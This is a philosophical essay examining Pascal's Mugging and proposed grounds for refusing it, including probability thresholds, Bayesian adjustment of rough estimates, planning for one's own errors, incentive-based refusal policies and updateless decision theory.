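The rule needs a threshold below which a probability counts as tiny, and suggestions vary enormously. The last of the nine options in Hampton's survey is to go by "vibes", on the grounds that worrying about unlikely things seems paranoid and other people will make fun of you. Hampton tentatively puts the threshold for this option at 10 per cent, except for things that seem normal, such as wearing a seat belt. The only drawback Hampton lists is that it's arbitrary. The joke has a serious point, because the exception for normal things largely determines which unlikely risks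 the agent ignores, and there is no reason for it.

More careful proposals have a milder version of the same problem. Kaj Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, would ignore an event if you should expect it to happen less than once in your lifetime, but he admits that choosing "once" feels a little arbitrary. Hampton reports that Christian Tarsney has suggested a threshold of about one in a billion for practical purposes. Schwitzgebel mentions one in 10³⁰ to illustrate what a threshold might look like. These figures come from different theories and are not all meant to answer the same question. But a pattern-matcher who says only that the probability must be "tiny" could use any threshold in this range.

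She also has to decide what to count as one case, as the driver without a seat belt did. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking both ways carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who did it every day for 70 years could expect about 0.2 serious injuries.

Schwitzgebel can reply that many useful distinctions are vague. Nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a person tall, but some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't. Likewise, the threat to 3^^^^3 people is clearly a case for the rule and buying fire insurance clearly isn't, whatever we say about the cases between them. This is a good answer to critics who demand an exact boundary, but not to those who ask why the boundary should fall in one region rather than another. We can explain why someone counts as tall by pointing to their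 height, but a pattern-matcher still needs to say what the clear muggings have in common that makes it right to ignore them.

The most promising trigger for setting such a case aside is poor evidence. If a probability is mostly guesswork, multiplying it by a vast payoff multiplies the error too, so an agent has some reason to distrust the product. The post *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* proposes a reversal test instead, which is close to the argument that opposite possibilities cancel. If either idea works, there is a reason to adopt the rule besides the verdict it gives. But then the poor evidence or the cancelling justifies the refusal, and recognising the pattern is only a quick way to notice that one of them applies.

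### When a large payoff makes a case look like a mugging

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, complains that people apply the pattern of Pascal's Wager to arguments without checking that it fits. He had told a companion that our current physics rules out living forever but may be wrong. If an infinite future is possible, he argued, losing it would outweigh any finite mistake a person or a species could make. The companion asked whether this was a form of Pascal's Wager.

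Yudkowsky had often heard people dismiss cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, by comparing it to Pascal's Wager. They did so when someone pointed out that cryonics, if it works, could give you at least a thousand more years of life. Yudkowsky thinks that these critics misunderstand what is wrong with the Wager. In his view, it fails because the probability is minute and equally improbable gods offer opposite rewards for the same act, not because the reward is large. The critics notice a large payoff, are reminded of the Wager, and assume that its other features must be present too. As he describes it, they reason that the argument for cryonics would work even if the probability were tiny, because the payoff is so large. They then conclude that the probability is tiny and that there is no point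 in thinking about cryonics.

The third step doesn't follow. An argument that would still work at a tiny probability may also work at a large one, so you can't tell from the argument alone how large the probability is. Yudkowsky believes cryonics has a substantial chance of working. He thinks revival should be possible if the brain stores memories as scientists now think, nothing disrupts the companies that look after the patients, and technology keeps advancing. A sceptic can reasonably doubt each of these conditions, but she has to give reasons other than the length of the promised life.

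*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* describes a similar experience. Its author argued on LessWrong that we should care about insects even if we think there is only a 10 per cent chance that they can suffer, and many readers called this a Pascal's mugging. But 10 per cent is higher than the one-in-12 chance of rolling a total of three or less with two dice, and nobody would call that chance negligible if their life depended on it.

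A defender of the strict rule can say that all these critics are misusing it, because it applies only to tiny probabilities and not to a 10 per cent chance. That answers the objection to the rule itself but makes the rule less convenient. The agent has to judge the probability on its own merits, without letting the size of the payoff influence her, before she knows whether she may set the offer aside. People liked laughing such offers off because it seemed to spare them that work.

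Yudkowsky has some sympathy for the practical instinct behind the rule. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he writes that anyone who plans a life around a one in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certainly doomed in practice. He makes an exception for people who have underestimated the chance. In his example, the physicist Leo Szilard saw early that nuclear chain reactions might be possible and had to persuade Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Someone who dismisses an idea because it sounds too momentous may never look at the evidence that would change their estimate.

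### A pint, a plague and no mugger

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) raises the opposite problem for the rule with a story. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Blaise Pascal that humanity will die out unless he buys the stranger a pint. The descendant, who maximises expected utility like his ancestor, immediately recognises the trick and accuses the man of attempting a Pascal's Mugging. The man says he has never heard of it and gives him some academic papers to read.

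From the papers, Pascal learns that the Earth should stay habitable for around a billion years. If a billion people are alive at any one time, about ten quadrillion people could live in the future, or 10¹⁶. The mugger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone. Pascal gives this one chance in a billion. The mugger adds that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and is the only organisation close to having one for this disease. It is £2 short on its electricity bill, no other pub sells its beer, and the mugger has left his wallet at home. Pascal thinks that even if the plague is real, there is only one chance in a million that his £2 would make the difference. The rest is multiplication:

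10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity might survive the plague and die out later from some other cause, and he puts the chance of this at 99 per cent. The mugger agrees to divide the expected benefit by a hundred, which leaves a tenth of a life for the price of a pint. He takes a life to be about 20,000 days. Pascal buys the drink when the mugger says it is still worth 200 of them, although by the mugger's own figures it is worth 2,000.

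He recognised the pattern before he heard any numbers, but that didn't help him. By his own standards, he had no good reason to stop calculating, so his suspicion only lowered his probability estimate. The strict rule wouldn't have helped either, because two of the four warning signs were missing. The stakes came from published research, and the mugger couldn't have raised them at will.

As Pascal turns to leave, the mugger warns him that he will be mugged for every waking moment of the rest of his life, even without a mugger. Every action has some minute chance of helping to destroy humanity. Suppose Pascal is choosing between two shops, and the road to one passes an important diplomatic building. Taking that road makes him slightly more likely to crash into an envoy who is about to secure a treaty that would reduce the threat of nuclear war. On this account, he should drive to the other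 shop.

Pascal replies that he can make up an equally good story about the other shop. The shop near the diplomats has calming light blue packaging, while the other has bright orange, which makes people more likely to lash out. If he spends his money at the blue shop, he helps to keep it in business, and some future leader might shop there instead of at the orange shop and be less likely to make a rash decision that endangers the world. He proposes to treat the two risks as equal and choose whichever shop suits him. The mugger praises the story but says that Pascal is wrong to treat the risks as equal, because two possible stories need not be equally likely, and when the whole future is at stake, the smallest difference decides the matter. The mugger concludes that Pascal must always look for the action least likely to end humanity, even if that action is murder.

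An agent who looks for suspicious strangers will find none here. She could extend her rule to stories she thinks up herself, and ignore any remote chain of events supported only by her ability to imagine it. That seems a reasonable way to treat the envoy. Since she has already agreed not to maximise expected utility in such cases, she can also do what Pascal wanted and choose her shop by its prices.

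If Balfour's mugger is right that every choice has some remote bearing on the future of humanity, the agent must use the rule all the time, though it began as an exception to ordinary expected-utility reasoning for a rare kind of offer. She is then calculating only with the consequences she has decided to count, and she needs an account of which ones those are. Schwitzgebel accepts something like this. He thinks we should discount the extreme long-term future as well as extreme improbabilities, since physics suggests that almost every action probably has infinitely many good and bad effects, and no formal theory can add them up.

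She also cannot avoid the problem by declining to engage with such cases. Declining the mugger's offer leaves her where she was, but a homeowner who refuses to think about hurricanes will still either have insurance or not when the storm arrives. Someone choosing between two shops, or deciding whether to pay for a precaution, will also end up doing one thing or the other, and needs some basis for the choice.

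### A claimant who knows the rule

Balfour's mugger does better than Bostrom's because he changes his story to suit his victim. In the forum exchange about scams, the commenter who favoured pattern-matching pointed out that a swindler only needs to know how you reach your conclusions. If you learn to spot one sort of trick, he'll use another, which leads to an arms race. The commenter also suspected that any cleverer method would just be a deeper kind of pattern-matching.

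Some of the signs are harder to remove than others. If the mugger makes his claim checkable, his victim may find out that he is lying. If he leaves a deposit to show that large promises cost him something, he risks losing money. In both cases, getting round the rule gives her real evidence or security. He can much more easily take the stakes from a respectable source, as Balfour's mugger does, or tell a story with so much plausible detail that a probability of one in a quadrillion seems to leave ample room for doubt. A rule that relied mainly on the first three signs would therefore be harder to evade than one that relied on how improbable an offer sounds.

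An agent could go further and refuse every unusual offer, like a rock with "no deal" written on it, as one forum contributor put it. Nobody could trick such an agent into paying, but it would also ignore the man handing out $20 notes and do nothing about an asteroid.

### Can uncodified judgement be enough?

Even if the rule always picked out the right cases, we still wouldn't know what was wrong with the calculation. Bostrom's Pascal could find no mistake in the mathematics. An agent who relies on pattern-matching hasn't found one either, and has only decided not to act on the result.

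Schwitzgebel argues that the numbers took formal decision theory outside the range where it works. In the comments below his post, Chappell worries that this is a cop-out. Beckstead and Thomas's proof doesn't depend on anyone using a formula. Any dispositions that cover all the devil's offers, however informal, are reckless, timid or intransitive. Chappell therefore thinks it is misleading to blame *formal* decision theory, and that if something breaks down in these cases, it must be the idea that there is a right thing to do.

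Schwitzgebel answers that a formal theory commits you in advance to a response to every offer, and that he doesn't need to commit himself in this way. If he really met the devil, there might be one most reasonable thing to do, or several, but he can't know now what it would be. He doubts that he even understands an offer of 10⁵⁰⁰ years of life. He isn't sure that the person at the end of it would still be him, or that the value of years of life simply adds up. He accepts transitivity as a generally reasonable principle but doesn't promise to follow it everywhere. He adds that there may be no logical principle he would commit to without exception, not even the one forbidding contradictions.

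This is a fair reply about the devil, whom nobody expects to meet, but it is less satisfying about the mugger. Balfour's shopper has to choose a road this afternoon, and "do the reasonable thing", which Schwitzgebel offers half-seriously as an informal decision theory, won't help her if she doesn't know what is reasonable. His view also permits her to ignore the calculation but doesn't clearly require it. Schwitzgebel would find it strange if someone kept using the tool and paid the mugger, but it isn't obvious that he could call that choice irrational.

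Even so, people often judge well without being able to state a rule. A fluent speaker can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing why, and that doesn't make her judgement irrational. Hampton sketches a similar defence of going by vibes. Humans had to avoid real dangers without being paralysed by imaginary ones, and natural selection, culture and personal experience may have given us roughly the right amount of caution, which only has to work. A commenter on *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggested that people may have developed a defence against conmen, which leads them to reject big promises backed by shaky probabilities. He dropped his plan to study this empirically, so it remains a guess.

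Hampton rejects the defence. Instincts about risk probably don't carry over well to new situations, and Hampton thinks they already serve us badly in the present one. Hampton also suspects that the argument is more sophisticated than anything people who rely on vibes have in mind. This third objection seems weak, because the fluent speaker doesn't have a theory of her own competence either.

The doubt about new situations is more serious, because skilled judgement usually comes from practice with cases whose outcomes people get to see. People have a lot of experience with swindlers, so someone who feels sure that a stranger promising an astronomical reward is lying has good reason to trust the feeling. But the mugger can accept that he is lying with a probability of 0.9999999999999999. His argument concerns the remaining chance, and no one has had practice in deciding whether to ignore one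 chance in 10 quadrillion of such a reward. People do ignore remote possibilities every day and do well by it, as a pattern-matcher could point out, but those possibilities had ordinary stakes, and expected-utility reasoning would usually have justified ignoring them too.

A person who laughs at the mugger and walks on may well be reasonable, even if she can't say what is wrong with his argument. She has good grounds for thinking that something is, just as a student can be confident that a proof that 1 = 2 contains a mistake before she finds the division by zero. But that confidence wasn't enough for Yudkowsky, who had to imagine building an agent that would refuse and needed something he could write into the program.

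## Can expected-utility reasoning itself justify a rule of refusal?

An agent that maximises expected utility could write a refusal rule into its own program if it calculated that doing so was best. Suppose a woman works out, before she has met any muggers, that always refusing them has the highest expected utility. She could then refuse a mugger for the same reason that she insures her house, and it would be hard to call her rule ad hoc.

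Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) explores this idea in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the bargain he has just struck. Arnauld warns him that a local gang preys on people who maximise expected utility, and wonders whether Pascal would still accept such deals if he planned ahead.

Suppose Pascal plans at home how to respond to a mugger he will meet tomorrow. Depending on how trustworthy the mugger looks, Pascal will assign some probability *p*, perhaps 10⁻¹² or 10⁻²⁰, to his being honest. The mugger will then offer *u* days of happy life, with *u* large enough that *p* × *u* exceeds the one unit that the wallet is worth. At home, Pascal assigns the same probability *p* to the honesty of a mugger who looks like that. The offer therefore has the same expected value in advance as it will in the alley, and his best plan is to accept every time.

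This holds for any agent who updates her beliefs correctly and whose plan affects nothing except her own choice, as long as the expected utilities are finite. Expected-utility reasoning can favour a refusal rule only if one of these conditions fails. For example, the agent might misjudge the evidence when she meets the mugger, or people might make her different offers because they know her rule.

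### A correction for rough estimates

*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky's post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues against donors who multiply several guesses together, act on the result, and defend this by saying the result is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky compares them to someone who prefers a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, though most people would trust the second rating more.

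The website BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. Three five-star reviews then give a beer a score of about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give it about 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, and real reviews gradually outweigh them.

A charity's estimated value doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the spread of the agent's uncertainty instead. Before she hears the estimate, her beliefs about the value of an action follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. (About two-thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean.) She then receives an estimate *x*, whose error is also normal, with standard deviation *e*. Dario Amodei, who did the mathematics for the post, showed that her new mean should be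 the average of *m* and *x*, weighted by the inverse of each variance:

adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. If the error is 10, the same estimate becomes about 0.1.

Karnofsky treats a mugger's claim as an estimate *x* whose error *e* is equal to *x*, so the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. With the same prior, the formula gives *x*/(*x*² + 1), which is just under 1/*x*. If ordinary uses of the money do some good, a prior mean of 1 may be more realistic. The adjusted value is then (*x*² + *x*)/(*x*² + 1), or about 1 + 1/*x* when *x* is large.

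| Claimed value *x* | Expected value if the claim has a 0.01% chance of being right | Adjusted value, prior mean 0 | Adjusted value, prior mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 1.089 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 | 1.000001 |

The second column shows the reasoning that Karnofsky opposes. The donor's discount is the same however large the claim is, so a large enough claim will always overcome it, even if she thinks the claim is 99.99 per cent likely to be worthless. In the other columns the discount grows with the claim, and a threat to harm one person counts for more than a threat to harm 3^^^3 people, as Karnofsky thinks it should.

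The agent can still learn from better evidence. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky considers several independent, equally rough estimates that all come to *x*. With *K* estimates and a prior mean of 0, the adjusted value is *Kx*/(*x*² + *K*). Its maximum is 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four, and 5 with a hundred. So a hundred independent witnesses could give the agent reason to consider a mugger's offer, but only if the promise were fairly modest.

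The correction has good independent support. It is drawn from everyday examples about restaurants and beer, and a teacher would apply it to a pupil who did surprisingly well in one short test. It is also compatible with expected-utility reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord and others pointed out in the comments that Karnofsky objects to a careless way of calculating expected value and could still maximise it. Of the five premises in the argument for paying, he denies that the probability falls more slowly than the payoff rises.

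This argument for refusing is slightly odd, however, because with a prior mean of 1, paying the mugger comes out a little better than an average use of the money. The agent refuses only if she has a better use for it, as Karnofsky says she probably does. She might also reasonably start from a lower mean, since giving money to a stranger in an alley is not a typical use of it. But then she has to decide which class of actions paying the mugger belongs to, and Karnofsky admits that people can dispute this and that he can't usefully state his own prior for charities.

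### What keeps the adjusted value down

In this model, the mugger's claim is very weak evidence. When the error is as large as the estimate, an agent is only about 1.65 times as likely to hear *x* if the true value is *x* as when it is zero. Her beliefs therefore change little, and her decision depends on how much probability she already gave to enormous values.

A normal prior has thin tails, meaning that probability drops so quickly away from the mean that extreme values get almost none. Kaas (2013) notes in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* that the probability density ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻²² of the density at the mean.

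Suppose instead that the agent has a fat-tailed prior. She thinks that paying is worth at least 1, and that the chance of its being worth *v* or more is 1/√*v*, so a value a hundred times larger is only ten times less likely. If the rest of Karnofsky's model stays the same, the adjusted value now rises with the size of the claim, *x*, instead of shrinking, and is roughly 2√*x*. A claim of 10¹² is then worth about two million, and for any price the mugger asks, some claim is large enough to outweigh it.

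The tail can be thicker than a normal distribution's. If the chance of a value of *v* or more is 1/*v*^1.5, a value a hundred times larger is a thousand times less likely, and the adjusted value settles near 3 however much the mugger promises. In GiveWell's second post, Karnofsky says that normal distributions aren't crucial to his argument. Kaas quotes him on what is crucial, which is that the chance of having an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. Roughly, the agent is safe if paying had a finite expected value before the mugger spoke. Yudkowsky's agent, whose prior favours whatever a short program can describe, lacks this protection.

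The result also depends on how the claim's error grows with its size. If the error stayed at 10 however large the claim became, then even with a normal prior centred on 0 the adjusted value would be *x*/101, which has no upper limit. Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested half the estimate or its square root. Either would be enough to protect the agent. With the square root, the adjusted value approaches 1 but never exceeds it.

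Karnofsky thinks it is more defensible to use a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of an action's value follows a bell curve. With this prior, the size of the error in the claim matters more. Suppose the prior centres on a value of 1 with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the claim's error has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. A claim of 10¹⁰⁰ then has an adjusted value of about 10¹¹, and larger claims have higher adjusted values. The agent can avoid this by assuming that the error, in orders of magnitude, also grows with the claim. That seems right for a mugger, who can say 10¹⁰⁰⁰ as easily as 10¹⁰⁰, but it is a further assumption about muggers that doesn't follow from the log-normal prior.

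Thin-tailed priors also cause problems outside Pascal's Mugging. Carl Shulman, commenting on GiveWell's second post, noted that vaccinating people in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. Someone who held that prior couldn't believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination had done so much more good than ordinary charity. She would have to conclude that the records were mistaken or faked.

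Shulman also thinks that a normal or log-normal prior leads to an absurd prediction. If humanity lasts long enough to build an enormous civilisation, then some cheap precautions against extinction, such as tracking asteroids, do an immense amount of good. But under this prior, almost certainly nothing does that much good. So someone could conclude by reasoning alone that humanity is almost certainly doomed or will stay small.

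Karnofsky agrees that nobody should literally hold a normal prior about lives saved. He defends a sceptical prior by appeal to experience, since people have seen the results of many actions and few of them were extraordinary. That is a good reason to doubt large claims, but a weaker reason to doubt them in strict proportion to their size all the way up to 3^^^3, because no one has experience anywhere near that range. Kaas gives the analogy of someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere. She can expect the first swan she sees in the southern hemisphere to be white, but she isn't entitled to put the chance of another colour at one in a million.

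Karnofsky also counts it in favour of a strong prior that a weak one leaves people open to Pascal's Mugging. He says he trusts his intuitions more than the framework, and would probably keep his objections if the framework turned out to be flawed. Kaas replies that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that we can't choose one on the grounds that it leads to sensible decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risks and wanted an answer to Karnofsky, paid Kaas to write the reply, but the objection holds. If the agent thins the tail of her prior in order to refuse the mugger, her refusal is still ad hoc, even if a formula produces it.

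### Planning for your own mistakes

Karnofsky's agent is safe because a larger promise makes her more doubtful. Bostrom's mugger prevents Pascal from responding this way by getting him to name his probability before he hears the promise. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal has already named his probability in this way, so his only remaining defence is that he may have got it wrong.

Arnauld points out that the difference between a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and one of 10⁻¹⁹ can turn a good deal into a bad one, and that no one is good at judging probabilities this small. Pascal therefore decides to commit today to a plan that allows for his likely mistakes.

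The argument begins with two types of mugger. Given their appearance, one type has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest, and the other 10⁻²⁰. Pascal is equally likely to meet either, and his judgement of which type he has met is no better than a coin toss. Whichever type he decides on, the mugger offers him enough days to make the deal worth 1.5 by Pascal's estimate, against a price of 1.

Since Pascal's guess carries no information, the probability that he should plan with is the average of the two, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The value of each deal is then:

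- If he judges the mugger to be the more honest type, the offer is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, worth 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 1.5 × 10¹⁶ = 0.75.
- If he judges the mugger to be the less honest type, the offer is 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, worth 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 1.5 × 10²⁰ = 7,500.

Pascal's best plan is to refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems especially shady. He finds this bizarre, but the arithmetic is sound. When his estimate of the chance that the mugger will deliver is very low, he has more reason to think it is too low, and the mugger has raised the offer to compensate.

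Planning ahead therefore gives an expected-utility maximiser a reason to refuse some muggers whom she would otherwise pay, but not the mugger in Bostrom's example. The correction only halves the value of the honest-looking mugger's offer. Bostrom's mugger made an offer worth 100, so the corrected value is 50, and Pascal should still accept.

Pascal objects to the model. If he knows that his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them when he meets the mugger and keep his probability at 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger would then have to base his offer on that figure, and Pascal could safely plan to accept every time. Arnauld agrees about the simple case but replies that real people aren't completely hopeless at judging character, so Pascal should change his probability a little when he sees the mugger, and he may misjudge how much.

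### The log-odds model

Arnauld's second model assumes that Pascal's judgement is poor but still informative. It measures probabilities by their log odds, the logarithm to base 10 of *p*/(1 − *p*). For very small probabilities this is nearly the same as the exponent, so 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of about −16. Before Pascal meets the mugger, he thinks the probability his evidence will really support is normally distributed on this scale, with a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2. His estimate of that probability will have an error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so he is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

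Arnauld argues that errors in Pascal's probability estimates will make him overvalue offers. A tenfold overestimate adds more to an expected value than a tenfold underestimate takes away. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle figure. Arnauld says that if Pascal estimates a probability of 10⁻¹², he should plan to divide it by 225, and so refuse a mugger who offers a hundredfold return.

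The distributions that Russell states don't lead to that figure. Karnofsky's weighting formula applies here too, with −16 as the prior mean and −12 as the estimate:

mean = (−16/4 − 12/9) / (1/4 + 1/9) ≈ −14.77

variance = 1 / (1/4 + 1/9) ≈ 2.77

The most likely log odds are thus −14.77. But Pascal needs the average probability, which the higher possibilities raise. For a normal distribution in base-10 logarithms, the average is 10 to the power of the mean plus 1.15 times the variance. Here that is 10 to the power of −14.77 + 3.19, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹². Pascal should therefore raise his estimate of 10⁻¹² slightly instead of discounting it.

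| Pascal's estimate | Correction Russell gives | Correction from the stated distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | divide by about 5,000 | divide by about 9 |
| 10⁻¹² | divide by 225 | multiply by about 2.6 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | multiply by about 1,500 | multiply by about 900,000 |

Using 0.36, the reciprocal of the variance, instead of the correct value, the variance of 2.77, reproduces all three published corrections to within rounding. A mistake of this kind seems the most likely explanation.

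Arnauld is right that errors of this sort inflate the average estimate when the true probability is fixed. But Pascal knows only his estimate and has to infer the true probability, which could be several orders of magnitude higher or lower. The higher possibilities also dominate the average of the possible true probabilities, and in this model they more than cancel the discount for most of the estimates he might make. He should lower only estimates above about 4 × 10⁻¹², which he would make with about one mugger in ten. If he met someone exactly like Bostrom's mugger and again estimated 10⁻¹⁶, he should multiply that estimate by about 1,500, which would raise the value he puts on the offer from 100 to about 150,000.

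A more confident prior would protect Pascal better. If its standard deviation were only half an order of magnitude, he should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by about 4,000. As in Karnofsky's model, the protection comes from being nearly sure beforehand that the mugger's chances are no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵. Here it works only against a limited range of offers, because the mugger can respond to a discount of 4,000 by offering a 10,000-fold return. Russell's characters accept this limit. Arnauld tells Pascal that the discount "will always be finite", so he should still plan to accept some extreme offers, and correcting the arithmetic strengthens that conclusion.

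The two kinds of correction apply to different uncertainties. Karnofsky's agent is unsure about the total value of paying, which includes the size of the promised reward, so she becomes more doubtful whenever the mugger promises more. Russell's Pascal is unsure only about the chance that the mugger is honest. Once he has corrected that chance, it stays the same however much the mugger promises.

A finite discount can still change a decision when no one is adjusting the stakes to overcome it. Arnauld imagines benefactors in the 21st century who must choose between nets that ward off deadly fevers and an attempt to build magical machines that might help far more people. If they tend to overestimate the machines' chance of success a thousandfold, correcting that error might well change their choice.

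Such mistakes are especially likely when someone compares many options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains why a person who picks whatever looks best will usually be disappointed, even if her estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten projects are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the project that looks best will seem to be worth about 1.5. An agent who searches through strange hypotheses for the one with the highest expected utility will tend to find the one she has overestimated most.

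### Mugged again tomorrow

Arnauld warns Pascal that he will lose his wallet again at this rate. Pascal is delighted, because by his own reckoning each mugging gives him a surplus of 99 Utils, and he hopes for many more.

The gang's scheme isn't a money pump, because it doesn't leave him with a certain loss, though it would look like exploitation to anyone watching. Suppose he hands over a wallet every day for 50 years. He loses 18,250 wallets, and if each mugger has an independent chance of 10⁻¹⁶ of keeping his word, the chance that even one of them does is about two in a trillion. But he thinks each wallet buys a chance worth more than the wallet, and the total expected value of those chances is more than 1.8 million Utils. Showing him his losses won't persuade him, because he expected them.

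Pascal does have one reason to be more selective. His money is limited, and if he gives it all to the first mugger, he will have none left for a more convincing one. An expected-utility maximizer with a fixed budget should therefore ask questions, compare offers and turn most of them down. But this doesn't justify a rule of refusing every mugger, because Pascal would be saving his money for the best offer he could find.

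Incentives seem to give Pascal a better reason to refuse. If the mugger's gang knows that he pays, it will send more people, and if it knows that he never does, it will go elsewhere. Pascal could also consider the mugger's own incentives. Once a selfish mugger has the wallet, he gains nothing by keeping his promise, so he won't, however many happy days he offered.

Both points are sound, but they have a limited effect on the calculation. The second makes Pascal's probability very small, but he had already allowed for that when he chose 10⁻¹⁶, and he can't rule out that this man is generous or enjoys keeping promises. The first shows that a reputation for refusing saves Pascal some money. Suppose it saves him a wallet a day for 50 years, or 18,250 Utils. The same reputation would lose him the offer of an honest Operator, who might approach him only once in that time. If that offer is 10²¹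 happy days and Pascal still gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, he is giving up 100,000 Utils in expectation, which is more than his reputation saves him.

If a refusal policy saves *S* but forgoes a reward of size *V* that has probability *p*, it has a lower expected utility than paying whenever *V* is greater than *S*/*p*. If *S* is a lifetime's savings instead of one wallet, the mugger only has to name a larger number. The same is true if *S* includes time saved, embarrassment avoided, or the benefit to other people of having fewer muggers on the streets, as long as *S* is finite and the reward stays in the calculation.

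### Threats and promises

Bostrom's mugger promises a reward, whereas the mugger in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people. Expected-utility reasoning treats the promise and the threat alike when the agent is already facing the mugger, but it can treat them differently when she chooses a policy in advance.

Someone who makes threats for money has no reason to threaten a person he knows will never pay, so a reliable policy of refusal can prevent both the threat and the harm. The prevented harm counts in favor of refusing, and it is as large as the harm threatened. A person who refuses may also be safer than one who pays, because paying attracts threats, and some of the people who make them may be cruel, careless or dishonest enough to do the harm anyway.

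Suppose beings with the power to kill 3^^^^3 people exist. A woman known for paying receives threats from 1,000 of them over her life, and one in 1,000 carries out the threat even though she paid. She can expect one massacre. A woman known for refusing receives only five threats, and one in ten is carried out even though the being gains nothing by it. She can expect half a massacre, and this difference matters far more than the money she saves. Refusing is better however many people each massacre would kill, and however unlikely it is that such beings exist, because the number of victims and the probability that the beings exist are the same under both policies.

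This is an expected-utility argument for a refusal rule, and it doesn't require a bounded utility function or a thin-tailed prior. But it depends on guesses about how mythical beings behave. If half of the refused threats were carried out, the refuser could expect two and a half massacres, and paying would be better. If those who receive payment always keep their word, paying is better unless a refusal policy is certain to prevent the harm. Any remaining chance of harm, multiplied by a large enough number of victims, would outweigh the five dollars.

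The argument also works only if the mugger knows about the policy and wants the money. Kaas mentions refusing for game-theoretical reasons as a possible way out, but objects that someone can modify the case to make game theory irrelevant. The mugger might have picked his victim at random, for example, without knowing or caring what sort of person she was. Or he might tell her to throw the five dollars into a river, so that he gains nothing. In Balfour's story about the plague and the brewery's electricity bill, the danger comes from an organisation that has no interest in whether Pascal buys a pint, so refusing to buy it wouldn't discourage anybody.

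The case for refusing is even weaker when the mugger promises a reward rather than threatening harm. If an honest Operator learns that an agent never pays and therefore doesn't approach her, she loses the reward without avoiding any harm. Against the happy days she has lost, she can count only the money she has saved from swindlers. Incentives might therefore lead an expected-utility maximiser to refuse Yudkowsky's mugger and still pay Bostrom's.

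### Choosing by policy

Under some decision theories, an agent should choose by policy even when she is already facing the mugger. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory is the best known. According to the LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent should follow the best mapping from observations to actions, as judged by her prior beliefs. She does what she would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about her situation, even if she never made the commitment.

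Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* mentions that agents of this kind "resist simple forms of blackmail". They refuse because an agent who would pay invites the threat. They don't need a reputation or a binding promise, provided that the blackmailer can predict them. Their refusal is also more stable than that of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, which may see the value of a refusal policy in advance but abandon it once threatened, because refusing can no longer deter the threat.

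The same reasoning can make an updateless agent hand over money when other agents would not. In Counterfactual Mugging, an accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (½ × $10,000) − (½ × $100) = $4,950, so the updateless agent pays.

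She pays Bostrom's mugger too. Let *h* be her prior probability that a man with his appearance and his offer will approach her. If he is no more likely to approach people who pay, the policy of paying him is worth *h* × (10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1), or 99*h*, which is positive for any *h* above zero. Evaluating the decision in advance multiplies its costs and benefits by the same number, so the better option stays the same. If a policy of paying also attracts swindlers, she should subtract what they would cost her, but a larger promise makes up for that, as before.

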